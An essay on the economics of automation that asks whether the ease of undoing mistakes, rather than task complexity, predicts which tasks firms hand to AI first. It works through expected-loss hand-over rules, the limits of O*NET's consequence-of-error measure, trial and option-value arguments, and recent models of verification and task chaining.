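# Does the ease of undoing mistakes predict which tasks are handed to AI first?

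## Tasks, automation and what it takes to undo a mistake

Economists who study automation try to work out which tasks machines take over, and in what order. One view is that people hand tasks to AI in order of how easily its mistakes can be undone, and that this matters more than how simple the tasks are. The more familiar view is that simple tasks go first and harder ones follow as the technology improves. The two views often lead to the same predictions, but their predictions differ for pairs of tasks like the following.

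A software engineer has to rename a function that several hundred files of a program use, and adjust everything that depends on it. The work takes two days. If it goes wrong, the engineer can undo it with one command, because programmers keep their work in version control, a system that stores every saved state of a project. In the same company, an accounts clerk pays an invoice by copying the account number, entering the sum and confirming, which takes a minute or two. If the clerk enters a stranger's account number by mistake, getting the money back depends on two banks and the stranger. On the simplicity view, the company should give AI the payment long before the code change, while on the recoverability view the code change should go first.

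Recoverability here means how easily and completely people can undo the effects of a mistake, taking into account how long they take to notice it. Handing over a task means letting an AI system carry it out, whether or not a person checks the result. Companies also care whether AI can do the task and whether anyone can tell good output from bad, and either concern could lead them to hand over tasks in the same order that recoverability would predict. Evidence can't decide between these explanations until "task", "first" and "undo" are defined more precisely than they usually are.

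### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Both views are about tasks, not whole jobs. Much of that focus goes back to Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), who started from what computers can do and worked out what that should mean for workers in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They argue that computers replace people in mental and manual tasks that can be done by following explicit rules, but make people more productive in non-routine problem-solving and complex communication. For a bank employee, ledger arithmetic is the first kind of task and discussing a difficult loan with a customer is the second, so the same computer can take away part of the job and raise the value of the rest. As long as the two kinds of task are imperfect substitutes (a bank can't make up for missing conversations with extra arithmetic), the model implies that the mix of tasks in people's work should shift measurably.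 They looked for that shift in data on job tasks going back to 1960.

The order they proposed depended on whether a programmer could spell out a task's steps, not on how simple the task was. A payroll calculation with four hundred tax rules follows explicit steps, even though it is laborious for a person. Nobody in 2003 could have written down the rules for clearing a dinner table, which people do easily. Today's language models learn from examples instead, so the old criterion gives much less guidance about which tasks will be automated next. Other criteria, such as how easily mistakes can be undone, could help predict that.

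Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later built a general model of automation based on tasks. In their 2018 article *The Race between Man and Machine*, production consists of a range of tasks, ordered by how large an advantage people have over machines. Machines can do the tasks up to a point set by technology, and firms use them for those tasks only where they cost less than labour. New tasks keep appearing at the end of the range where people have the greatest advantage. The model does not treat mistakes separately, but it helps show how the two views differ. Complexity mostly affects whether a machine can do a task, while recoverability affects whether using the machine costs less than labour, because its mistakes are part of its cost.

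A single job title can cover very different tasks. O*NET's *Software Developers* page, part of the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists seventeen. Developers modify existing software to correct errors, but they also consult customers about technical issues, coordinate the installation of systems, supervise programmers and train users. A developer can undo a bad modification with a command, but a customer who has bought hardware on a developer's bad advice can't undo the purchase as easily. Saying that "software development" went to AI early therefore doesn't test the recoverability claim, because it doesn't identify which of the seventeen tasks went.

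Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) reviewed research methods for the organisation that runs the O*NET database. In *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, they object that most studies of AI and work consider little besides tasks. Doing a job well also includes things no task list contains, such as volunteering to mentor junior colleagues. They expect AI to affect such behaviour far less, so task-based studies may overstate how much of a job AI can do. They also point out that tasks depend on one another, and that adding up separate task scores ignores this.

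The second objection matters a good deal for recoverability. A mistake in one task is often recoverable because a colleague is doing another, and scoring each task in isolation would miss this. The clerk's wrong payment comes to light because a bookkeeper compares the accounts with the bank statement at the end of the month. If the company hands both tasks to the same AI system, and the system misreads the invoice the same way both times, the payment becomes harder to recover although nothing about paying invoices has changed.

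### What "first" can mean

The claim that a task went to AI first can mean that people tried AI on it early, that AI soon did most of the work with a person still approving the result, or that AI did it unattended, so that its work took effect before anyone approved it.

The order of tasks may differ from one sense to another. A hospital doctor can ask a chatbot about a drug dose on the day the chatbot comes out, because reading the suggestion takes little effort and the doctor still writes the prescription. But it may be decades before the same hospital lets an AI system issue prescriptions by itself. Sorting incoming mail into folders could well follow the opposite pattern. Few people think of trying AI on it because it is so dull, but once somebody has set it up, there is little reason to approve each decision.

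How much recoverability matters should depend on whether a person approves the AI's output before it takes effect. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how people and AI systems should assign work to each other, classes sending an external email as irreversible and drafting one as reversible, though an office worker would probably call both "answering the mail". As long as a person reads the draft and sends it, AI does only the reversible part, and the only loss from a bad draft is the time it takes to delete it. Nearly every kind of office work has a similar reversible version, so there is no strong reason to expect recoverability to decide what people *try* with AI. Where AI does most of the work and a person approves it, most of the human effort goes into checking, so verifiability (how easily someone can tell whether an output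 is right) should matter more. Recoverability should matter most where nobody reviews the output before it takes effect.

That is reasoning about mechanisms, not a finding, and it assumes that people actually check the AI's work before approving it. A clerk who approves three hundred AI-prepared payments a day without reading them is in effect running an unattended system. But if the reasoning is roughly right, it limits what some kinds of evidence can show. For example, surveys of whether people ask chatbots about recoverable or irrecoverable things do little to support or weaken the recoverability view.

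Studies differ in which sense they measure, and their labels don't always make this clear. Putka and colleagues use "automation" only for AI systems that act without human approval, and "augmentation" for AI that assists people who stay responsible for the decisions. By those definitions, augmentation includes both a chatbot that answers one question about syntax and an AI system that writes a two-day code change, if an engineer glances at the change and clicks "approve". Counts of how often a task turns up in chatbot conversations come closest to measuring what people try. Exposure scores, which estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, measure none of the three senses.

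### Noticing, reversing, containing, and what is left

To recover from a mistake, someone has to notice it and then repair it, which takes time, effort or money. Before anyone notices, the mistake may spread, and it will spread further if nothing contains it. Some harm may remain even after a good repair. Tasks that look equally easy or hard to undo can differ a great deal in detection, repair, containment and lasting harm.

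Automated tests, if the project has them, often reveal a fault in a code change within minutes, though a subtle fault can go unnoticed for months. How far the fault spreads depends on where the change is made. A change to the engineer's own copy affects nobody else, and a company that releases changes to one per cent of its users first will usually hear about problems from those users. A command can restore the old files with almost no effort, but it does not undo what the program did while it had the fault. If the program wrote wrong prices into ten thousand customer orders, those prices have to be corrected separately, which takes much longer.

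People often notice that they have sent an email to the wrong person within a second of sending it, which is why some mail programs hold each message for a few seconds. After that, the sender can do very little. Recall functions generally work only inside an organisation's own mail system, and the sender can't stop the recipient from forwarding the message. The remaining harm depends almost entirely on the content. A second email can correct a wrong meeting time, but it mostly draws attention to an attachment listing the whole department's salaries.

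A bank transfer to the wrong account may go unnoticed until the supplier complains some weeks later, because the clerk's records show the invoice as paid. Whether the payment can be reversed depends on its type. A cardholder can often dispute a card payment, but an instant transfer is usually final unless the recipient agrees to return the money. The loss doesn't grow in the meantime, unless the clerk has saved the wrong account number for next month's payment. If the money is returned, the company has lost only some hours of work and perhaps a late fee.

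Whether a wrong drug dose can be undone depends largely on the drug. A patient given too much of an opioid may stop breathing within minutes, but ward staff can see this happening and reverse it with naloxone if they act fast. Too much of the antibiotic gentamicin can damage a patient's hearing over days, with no alarming sign at the start, and no treatment restores the hearing. Staff can contain the mistake by stopping the next dose, but only if somebody has noticed it. Any list of tasks would put both cases under the single task of "calculating a dose".

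When a hospital sends a medical record to the wrong person, the mistake is hard to undo on every count. Nothing breaks, so the hospital may never find out unless the recipient reports it. The hospital can't make the recipient forget what they read, and the recipient can easily copy the record. If the disclosure does harm, the hospital can undo almost none of it.

How a mistake turns out often depends on how long it takes someone to notice it, though people who talk about undoing mistakes mostly mean reversing them. Even a perfect undo command is useless if nobody knows about the mistake. An estimate of the average harm from an error therefore has to weigh the errors people catch in time, where the harm is limited to the effort of repair, against the ones they miss.

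The cases also show that how easily a mistake can be undone depends as much on the arrangements around a task as on the task itself. A bank that holds first payments to a new recipient for a day makes a wrong payment much easier to recover, while a software project without tests makes faults slower to notice. This complicates the claim that the easiest tasks to undo are handed to AI first, because companies can build a way to undo mistakes in order to hand a task over. If they do that mainly where AI is already good, the tasks AI does will be recoverable, but companies will have chosen them because of AI's ability. Recoverability would still be a condition for handing over a task, but it would be easy to meet and would not do much to predict in advance which tasks are handed over.

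The organization that decides whether to hand over a task may not be the one harmed by a mistake. A patient has to live with the disclosure of medical records that a hospital chose how to handle. A company may treat a mistake as recoverable because it costs the company little to fix, even if a customer has to spend a week on the phone. So how recoverable a mistake seems to the organization making the decision may be quite different from what an outsider would measure.

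### Severity, verifiability and complexity

Recoverability is easy to confuse with severity, complexity and verifiability (discussed above). Severity is how much harm a mistake does if nobody undoes it. Complexity is how hard a task is, which researchers measure by the time a skilled person needs, the education it requires or the number of steps. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven task characteristics, with separate entries for complexity, criticality (their word for severity), verifiability and reversibility. They define reversibility as the degree to which someone can undo the effects of a task. This is narrower than recoverability because it leaves out the time before anyone notices a mistake.

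The severity of a mistake doesn't determine whether it can be undone. Permanently losing the customer database would be a disaster for many companies, but with a backup from the night before, an administrator may be able to restore it in an afternoon, with only a day's entries lost. Tomašev and colleagues give deleting a database as an example of an irreversible task, which is right if there is no backup and mostly wrong if there is one. By contrast, someone who emails a tactless joke to the wrong colleague can't take it back, but it hardly matters by the next week.

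An output can be easy to verify but hard to recover from if it is wrong, as with a payment to the wrong account. Comparing the account number with the invoice takes ten seconds, but that doesn't help once the money has left. The reverse is true of a forty-page internal briefing about a market the company might enter. Few readers could tell whether it is right without redoing the research, but if somebody finds an error before the company acts on the briefing, they can simply replace the file.

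Undoing a mistake requires noticing it, and people usually notice mistakes quickly in work that is easy to verify, so recoverability and verifiability overlap by definition. They still differ, because verifying means examining the output itself, while people often notice a mistake through its consequences, such as a supplier's complaint. But in most data the two will rise and fall together. Tomašev and colleagues give formal verification of code and mathematical proofs as examples of highly verifiable work, and code is also one of the easiest things to restore. Someone who looks only at programming therefore couldn't tell which property explains its early move to AI.

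Of the two tasks at the start, the long code change is complex but recoverable, while the short payment is simple but hard to undo. Only pairs like this can be used to test the two views against each other. Under both views, AI would be given mail sorting early, because it is simple and recoverable, and brain surgery late, because it is complex and irrecoverable. Measures of complexity can also give conflicting results. An experienced radiologist may need only a minute or two to read a normal chest X-ray, after more than ten years of training, so the task is simple when measured by time but complex when measured by education.

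Tomašev and colleagues use their list to advise that irreversible tasks with effects in the real world need stricter controls on liability and authority than reversible ones. If companies followed that advice, reversible tasks would tend to run unattended earlier, but the paper does not study whether they do. It also gives a reason why severity could matter. For tasks with grave consequences in critical fields, it argues, rigorous monitoring adds so much to the cost of using AI that a person may be cheaper. On that argument, a company might keep AI away from the customer database even with a good backup, because the AI would need such close monitoring.

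### What O*NET measures

Testing the recoverability view across a whole economy would require recoverability ratings for a large number of tasks. The obvious source is O*NET, which covers more than 900 occupations. Of the 19 core studies of AI's effect on work that Putka and colleagues reviewed, 16 used its data. One O*NET item, "Consequence of Error", sounds like a measure of recoverability. In the current version, the question is "How serious would the result usually be if the worker made a mistake that ..." An older release had "readily" in place of "easily", which hints a little more at speed but means much the same.

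Anyone who answers this question has to assume that the mistake is hard to correct and then rate how serious the result would be. The answer therefore measures severity, not how often mistakes in the job are hard to correct. If workers in one occupation can't easily correct one mistake in a thousand, and workers in another can't easily correct every second mistake, the two occupations get the same score as long as those mistakes are equally serious. O*NET lists the item under "Criticality of Position", which is close to the DeepMind paper's word for severity.

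Software developers show why O*NET's consequence-of-error score is a poor measure of how easily mistakes can be undone. Asked how serious the result of a mistake would be if it were not readily correctable, 30% of them said "fairly serious", 13% said "not serious at all", and more than half chose a more serious rating. Yet developers have some of the best tools of any occupation for undoing mistakes. A researcher who used the score to measure recoverability would rank programming in the middle or lower, and would not expect AI to do as much of it as it does.

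Another drawback of the item is that its ratings apply to 894 occupations, not to single tasks, according to O*NET's *Work Context* page. A developer gives one answer for correcting bugs, training users and supervising colleagues, although the recoverability view is about the differences between those tasks. The answers also cover only mistakes made by people working at human speed. A clerk who misreads an invoice makes one wrong payment, but an AI system with the same misreading might make four hundred before the first supplier complains, which would make the spread of the mistake a much larger part of the problem.

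The Consequence of Error item might still be better than nothing as a rough stand-in for how hard mistakes are to undo. Across occupations, serious mistakes and uncorrectable ones probably go together to some extent. Surgeons and pilots, for example, would score high on both. But if a study found that AI does less in occupations with a high Consequence of Error score, the natural reading would be that severe mistakes keep AI out. The study would not show whether the ease of undoing mistakes also matters.

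Better data from O*NET do not seem to be on the way. In June 2026, Putka and colleagues proposed sixteen new measures of AI's impact for O*NET, but none is about undoing mistakes. The measures cover knowledge, skills, tasks, behaviour outside the task list, whole occupations and job advertisements, and most are about whether AI could automate a piece of work or help a person do it. Putka and colleagues warn that few people understand both a job and AI, as they must to rate AI's effect on that job. This would be less of an obstacle to rating recoverability, which mainly takes knowledge of the job. An accounts clerk can describe what happens after a wrong payment, how long it takes to be noticed and how often the money comes back, without knowing anything about AI.

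## How the cost of an error enters the decision to hand over a task

An accounts clerk who knows how wrong payments usually turn out can put an average price on them. The price depends on the detection rate, q, which is the share of errors that someone catches while repair is still possible. It also depends on R, the cost of repairing a caught error, and H, the harm from a missed one. The average loss per error, L, is

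L = qR + (1 − q)H

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose tests and colleagues catch 95% of the faults in a certain kind of code change, each repair costs $20, and each missed fault does $1,620 of damage. Caught faults then add $19 to the average cost per fault and missed faults add $81, so L is $100. Now suppose a company notices only 20% of its wrong payments in time, getting the money back costs $400 in fees and staff time, and each missed wrong payment costs $12,400. L is then $80 plus $9,920, or $10,000.

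For the code change, catching errors matters more than cheap repair. L would fall from $100 to $81 if repair cost nothing, but to $36 if the tests caught 99% of faults instead of 95%.

Recoverability affects q and R, and it also affects H when damage spreads until somebody stops it. Severity affects H. A high L therefore doesn't show that a mistake is hard to undo. An average loss of about $10,000 can come from a $12,400 harm that people usually miss, or from a million-dollar harm that they catch 99 times out of 100.

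### The hand-over rule

Let p be the share of tasks that a person gets wrong and a the share that AI gets wrong. A person's work on one task costs the company C, and the AI's work costs K, including whatever the company spends on checking it. With errors included, the average cost of one task is C + pL if a person does it and K + aL if AI does it. Handing over pays when

K + aL < C + pL

If S stands for the saving per task, C − K, this becomes

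a − p < S/L

The left side is how much more often AI makes mistakes than a person does. The right side is the tolerable excess error rate, at which the extra mistakes cancel the whole saving.

A company can gain by handing AI a hard task while keeping an easy one, if errors on the hard task cost much less. On a hypothetical hard task, AI errs 30% of the time and people 5%. Handing it over saves $40 (S) and each error costs $100 (L), so the company can tolerate an excess error rate of up to 40 percentage points. The actual excess is 25 points, which adds an average of $25 in losses and leaves a gain of $15 per task. On an easy task with the same saving, AI errs 2% of the time, one-fifteenth as often as on the hard task, and people err 1% of the time. Each error costs $10,000, however, so the company can tolerate an excess of only 0.4 points. The actual excess is 1 point, so handing over the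 task would add an average of $100 in losses to save $40, and the company keeps it.

Complexity mainly affects the error rates a and p, while recoverability affects the loss from an error, L. But complexity also affects the saving, S, which can favour handing over hard tasks. A two-day code change might save $1,000 of an engineer's time, while copying an account number for a payment might save $1. Even if the engineer has to redo the whole change after every caught fault, which raises L to about $1,050, the company can tolerate an AI error rate 95 percentage points above the human rate. For the payment, it can tolerate only one extra error in ten thousand.

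Engineers considered the consequences of errors when deciding what to automate long before language models existed. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided what a machine can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They proposed judging a design first by its effect on the human operator's performance, and then by secondary criteria that included the machine's reliability and how serious the consequences of its decisions and actions would be. They were advising designers on how far to automate, and did not predict which tasks companies would automate first.

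Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) prove a condition of the same form as the hand-over rule in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*. In their model of organisations with several layers of management, moving a task from a person to AI lowers cost exactly when the AI's cost, after an allowance for risk, is below the person's. The allowance covers unreliable output, breaches of rules and damage to reputation, and a separate parameter sets how much weight the organisation gives to those risks. They present their results as conditional statements about the cheapest allocation, not as forecasts. The hand-over rule has the same limitation, because it shows which tasks a cost-minimising company should hand over, and only data can show whether companies behave that way.

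The rule also assumes that an AI error costs as much as a human one. Suppose each AI error in the hard task costs $200, because the AI repeats it in several places before anyone notices, while a human error still costs $100. The extra loss is then $55 (30% of $200, less 5% of $100), so the company doesn't hand over the task.

### When AI makes fewer mistakes than people

Suppose a new model gets the easy task wrong 0.5% of the time, half as often as people, while errors remain as hard to undo as before and L stays at $10,000. Handing over the task now prevents an average of $50 in losses per task, on top of the $40 saving, so the company gains $90. If L were $1,000, it would gain $45. A larger loss per error was previously the reason to keep the task, but it now favors handing the task over because the model makes fewer errors than people.

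The extra expected loss from handing over a task is (a − p)L, where a and p are the error rates of AI and people, and L is the loss from each error. A larger L therefore counts against AI if it errs more often than people, and in its favour if it errs less often. In the second case, a large enough L can justify AI that costs more than a person. For example, if the AI and the checking together cost $20 more per task than a person, and the AI's error rate is half a percentage point lower, handing over the task saves money only if L is above $4,000. A company in that position would give AI the tasks with the most expensive mistakes and leave those with recoverable mistakes to people.

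The claim that recoverable tasks go first can therefore hold only while AI makes more mistakes than people on the tasks in question. As its error rates fall, AI becomes more reliable than people at one task after another, and driverless cars may already be an example. So an ordering that fits one generation of models could be wrong for the next.

### The range of losses, and who pays them

As long as AI errs more often than people, there is some reason to expect L, the loss per error, to affect the order in which tasks are handed over more than error rates do. The extra loss from using AI is L times the excess error rate, which can't be more than 100 percentage points. If that rate lies between 0.1 and 50 points for most of the tasks a company is considering, the highest is 500 times the lowest. L might range from about $1, for a bad draft that someone deletes, to $10 million, for a mistake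 that shuts down a factory, which is a factor of ten million. Ranking tasks by extra loss would therefore mostly reproduce their ranking by L.

These ranges are guesses, and the real difference in influence is probably smaller. Organisations take more care where mistakes are expensive, and some of that care, such as clearer instructions and more testing, should lower the AI's error rate on the same tasks, so the extra loss would vary less than L does. Savings also run from cents to thousands of dollars, so ranking tasks by S/L can give a different order from ranking them by L. Much of the range in L comes from severity, so even if L did dominate, that would not show that companies care more about how easily mistakes can be undone than about how bad they are.

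The rule also assumes that whoever decides pays for the errors. If the company in the easy-task example, with AI errors at 2%, bears only 30% of each $10,000 loss and its customers bear the rest, it counts $30 of extra losses per task instead of $100. Handing over the task saves the company $40, which is more than $30, so it does so, although the company and its customers together lose $60. A court ruling that made the company pay in full would reverse the decision, even if the AI and the ease of undoing its mistakes stayed the same.

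### Trying AI out before deciding

Companies seldom know how often an AI system will make mistakes on their own work until they have tried it. A company needs to compare roughly thirty tasks done by AI with as many done by people to distinguish an error rate of 30% from one of 5%, at a 5% significance level and 80% power. It needs about 4,700 of each to distinguish 0.5% from 1%. It could therefore keep assigning the easy task to people long after AI had become better at it.

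Environmental economists worked out in the 1970s how the chance to learn should change a decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that preserving wilderness that development would permanently destroy has an extra value, which they called quasi-option value, if people may later learn what the wilderness is worth. This is true even if the decision-maker is indifferent to risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages choose the irreversible option too often. His example was a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests.

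Both results apply to all-or-nothing choices, or to benefits that rise in proportion to the amount built, and economists have since argued about how far they extend. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than most had recognised but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. That exception matters little for a company deciding whether to hand over a routine task, because that decision is close to all-or-nothing.

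In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck turned this reasoning into a general theory of investment, in which committing money irreversibly is like exercising a financial option, because it gives up the chance to decide later. The hand-over rule above is a standard expected-value calculation. *Metis AI* (2026), which applies Dixit and Pindyck's theory to delegating work to AI, argues that such calculations treat the decision as a single event and so lead people to commit too early to irreversible actions.

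But a company can usually take a task back from the AI a week after handing it over, whereas the planners in Paris can't restore the forest, whatever they learn afterwards. The company still can't undo the losses from mistakes the AI has already made. Uncertainty can therefore be a reason to try AI on a task, provided the losses from mistakes during the trial are small enough.

Suppose the AI's error rate on a task is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, people make no errors, and handing over the task saves $40 each time (S). The average error rate is 11%, so if each error loses $300 (L), the expected loss is $33 per task. That is less than the saving, so the company gains on average by handing over the task right away, and it can still stop if the rate turns out to be 20%.

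If L is $1,000, the expected loss is $110, and a company that looked only at the average would keep the task. A trial of 100 tasks would almost certainly reveal the true error rate, since it would produce about two errors if the rate is 2% and about twenty if it is 20%. The trial would cost $70 per task on average, or $7,000 in total. There is a one-half chance that the rate is 2%, in which case the company gains $20 on every later task. The expected gain is therefore $10 per later task, so the trial pays off only if more than 700 tasks follow.

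| Loss per error (L) | Average result per task during the trial | Gain per later task if the error rate is 2% | Later tasks needed for a 100-task trial to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $7 gain | $34 | none |
| $500 | $15 loss | $30 | 100 |
| $1,000 | $70 loss | $20 | 700 |
| $1,500 | $125 loss | $10 | 2,500 |
| $1,900 | $169 loss | $2 | 16,900 |
| $2,000 or more | $180 loss or worse | nothing | a trial never pays |

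The number of later tasks needed to justify the trial rises steeply with the cost of an error, L, because a higher L makes the trial more expensive and reduces the company's gain from a good result. A company that does the task a few hundred times a year would run the trial if L were $500 but probably not if it were $1,500, while one that does it ten thousand times a year would run it in either case. How often a task comes up can therefore matter as much as how easily people can undo the mistakes.

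A company can make the trial much cheaper by stopping at the fifth error. At an error rate of 20%, this takes about 25 tasks. When L is $1,000, the average cost of the trial falls from $7,000 to about $1,000, and little more than a hundred later tasks are enough to make it worthwhile. But this works only if the company notices errors as they happen. If it discovers wrong payments only at the end of the month, all hundred payments in the trial will already have gone out. Slow detection therefore raises both the loss per error and the cost of finding out how good the AI is.

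Companies can also run the AI in parallel, where the AI and a person do the same task but only the person's work takes effect. If comparing the two outputs costs $5 per task, a trial of 100 tasks costs $500 however large L is. In the example where L is $1,000, the trial pays for itself after 50 further tasks. Parallel running weakens the recoverability claim, because mistakes that are hard to undo no longer stop a company from learning that its AI is good enough. However, the company saves no labour during the trial, and it can't see how customers would have responded to the AI's emails, which are never sent.

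Setting up an AI system also costs money that the company can't recover. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. If the firm deploys, it pays the full, irreversible cost of implementation and earns returns on today's AI, but benefits from only part of any later progress. Waiting costs nothing but teaches the firm nothing about using AI in its own organisation. A pilot builds that knowledge at a limited cost. In the model, uncertainty can make either waiting or piloting the better choice. The model covers money sunk in implementation, not harm from mistakes. However, the paper repeats a warning from earlier research that a staged decision works like an option only if its possible losses are limited. A pilot that can leak patient records may not meet that condition.

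Some organisations also demand more proof than the averages require. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI that is good at some tasks and poor at similar ones, starts from a threshold rule much like the one above. A user who knew the AI's error on each task would delegate whenever the error was below a tolerance. The paper then assumes that organisations in high-stakes fields want to be highly confident that delegation is safe, so they delegate less than the threshold would allow. Since they learn mainly from what they delegate, they also gather less of the evidence that might persuade them to delegate more. If that is right, recoverable tasks get a lasting head start, because each one a company hands over adds to its knowledge of the AI. The paper doesn't test whether organisations actually behave this cautiously.

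### Checking, feedback delays and neighbouring steps

In the model so far, the company chooses once between a person and AI, and S accounts for the cost of checking. In practice, the worker often decides how carefully to check. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who chooses how much of the work to give to AI and how much effort to put into checking the output. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and the worker redoes the task after catching one. Success makes the worker better off, while failure and effort make them worse off.

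In this model, giving AI the task without checking beats doing it by hand when the value of the effort saved is greater than the difference between the human and AI success rates, multiplied by the sum of the benefit of success and the loss from failure. This is the hand-over rule with different symbols. In the main numerical example, the benefit is 8, the loss is 6, and the success rates are 75% for the worker and 65% for the AI, so unchecked delegation is better for any worker whose effort on the task is valued at more than 1.4.

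In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker's payoff rises or falls in proportion to the share of work delegated, so the best share is either none or all. Workers either do the work by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. A tiny difference in checking ability can move a worker from one of these groups to another. When they add a cost that grows with the amount delegated, some workers delegate only part of the work and the change is more gradual.

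The example also shows that the decision depends heavily on who bears the losses from mistakes. The worker's employer has more at stake, gaining 14 from success and losing 12 from failure, but it bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. With unchecked delegation, the employer loses 2.6 through extra failures and saves at most 1.5, so it is always worse off. Any worker whose effort costs more than 1.4 still prefers unchecked delegation to manual work. Workers may therefore hand over tasks whose mistakes do great harm to the employer, because they bear little of that harm themselves.

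One extension of the model seems to count directly against the recoverability view. Huang and colleagues let workers reuse part of a faulty AI output, so that redoing a task costs only 80% as much as before. They describe the resulting behaviour as "nearly identical" to that in the original model. If companies handed over tasks because mistakes were easy to repair, one might expect a bigger change.

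The change they tested is small, though, and affects only R. In the main example, catching an AI error is worth 10.5 to the worker, minus the cost of redoing the task. For a worker whose cost is 2.5, the change raises the net value of a catch from 8.0 to 8.5. A worker who doesn't check gains nothing, because they catch no errors to repair. The extension doesn't change the detection of errors or the harm from missed ones, which made up $81 of the $100 in the code example at the start of this section. In Huang and colleagues' model, people never discover a missed error later and undo it. If they could, the loss from failure would be smaller. With a loss of 6, unchecked delegation beats manual work only if it saves the worker more than 1.4. Halving the loss to 3 would lower that threshold to 1.1. The result is therefore evidence that a slightly lower repair cost matters little, but it doesn't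 show whether recoverability as a whole matters.

Huang and colleagues use records of a single clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases to illustrate how the model's quantities could be estimated. The clinician matched the experts' full diagnosis in 17 cases alone and in 15 with AI, and the time per case fell by about a third with AI. Under the hand-over rule, using AI here is worthwhile only if an error costs less than about six times as much as a full reading, which seems unlikely for a missed disease. A difference of two cases is far too small to establish that the AI made the clinician worse. The estimate that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors, despite spending a lot of time checking, is more informative. A company that assumed a detection rate of 90% for such work would greatly underestimate L.

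*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) separates the cost of automating a task from the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automating falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying is an expert's wage multiplied by the feedback delay and divided by the expert's experience. The delay is the time until the true outcome becomes known, which is milliseconds for some programming errors and years for a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues treat it as the time someone is liable for an undiscovered error. This delay is close to the time it takes to notice a mistake, which is part of recoverability.

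With these two costs, Catalini and colleagues sort tasks into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The Runaway Risk Zone in Catalini and colleagues' model counts against the view that recoverability predicts which tasks go to AI first. In the model, firms deploy AI wherever it costs less than a worker's wage, even if nobody can afford to verify the output, and others bear part of the resulting harm. The order in which tasks go to AI in the model depends on how hard they are to automate, and feedback delay affects only whether people can check the work. Catalini and colleagues also say that the first widely used AI systems clustered where people can verify outputs in seconds, as with chat, images and short pieces of code,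 but this supports verifiability at least as much as recoverability.

The model's cost of verification is also a poor measure of how hard a mistake is to undo. With the same expert, a task whose outcome becomes clear after a year costs about half a million times as much to verify as one whose outcome is clear after a minute. That may be reasonable for a bad investment, which keeps losing money until someone notices. But a wrong entry in an archive that nobody consults can also go unnoticed for a year, and a clerk can then correct it in a minute. The model doesn't include the cost of repair, so it treats the two tasks alike if they cost the same to automate.

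Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, question whether the decision to hand a task to AI depends on the task's own properties at all. In their model, work is a sequence of steps, and AI can carry out several adjacent steps in a row, with a person checking only the result of the last one. Adding a step to such a chain makes failure more likely but avoids a separate check. In their three-step example, a person needs 25, 6 and 8 units of time for the steps. AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, and checking its output takes 25, 3.5 and 4 units.

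If each step is considered separately, the person should do the first two and AI should do only the third. That split takes 35.4 units in total. If AI does all three, the person only has to check the third. The whole chain succeeds about 26% of the time, so it takes nearly four attempts on average, at 4 units each, for a total of 15.6 units. The second step goes to AI even though AI usually fails at it, because AI does the steps on either side of it well.

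Demirer and colleagues also find signs of this in data. They combine human ratings of what AI can do with records of what people use AI for. They order the steps of each job using a catalogue written by practitioners for business processes and a language model for O*NET occupations. Similar steps are more likely to go to AI in workflows where AI also does the neighbouring steps. The data can't rule out every other reason why neighbouring steps might resemble each other, but the pattern is a problem for any theory that ranks tasks one at a time, whether by recoverability or by complexity.

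The model assumes that mistakes can be undone. When an attempt fails, the person notices and the AI tries again, so the only loss is the time for another check. In the formula for L, this means a detection rate of 100% and no lasting harm. The assumption is plausible for drafting a report but not for paying suppliers. In the three-step example, a lasting harm equivalent to just over 7 units of time per failed attempt would eliminate the chain's advantage over the separate arrangement.

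If failures can do lasting harm, a company has a reason to end the AI's chain of steps just before the one that nobody can undo. For example, the AI could prepare a payment and a person could check and release it. But that check takes time on every run, and when the earlier steps are reliable enough, the company saves money by letting the AI release the payment as well. Demirer and colleagues' data can't show which option companies choose, because they cover which steps AI carries out but not what a failed attempt costs.

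## How well task complexity predicts what is automated

Researchers have far more data on how hard tasks are than on the consequences of failed attempts, so they have tested complexity as a predictor much more thoroughly than recoverability. The argument for complexity is that AI fails more often at harder tasks and that people hand over tasks once AI can do them. If both claims held strongly, people would hand tasks to AI roughly in order of difficulty, leaving little for recoverability to explain.

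### Explicit rules and the first computers

In an earlier version of the argument, Autor and colleagues proposed that computers take over tasks with explicit rules, which they call routine. This theory worked well for the computers of its time. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine, but reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque isn't, because people do it without knowing how. Autor and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell".

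In their model, an economy's output is

(routine labour + computers)^(1 − β) × (non-routine labour)^β

where β lies between 0 and 1. Adding computers to routine labour means that one can fully replace the other. Multiplying by non-routine labour means that each hour of it becomes more productive as the amount of routine work grows, whether people or computers do that work. When computers get cheaper, industries with a lot of routine labour should therefore buy the most computers, cut routine labour and look for more people to do non-routine work.

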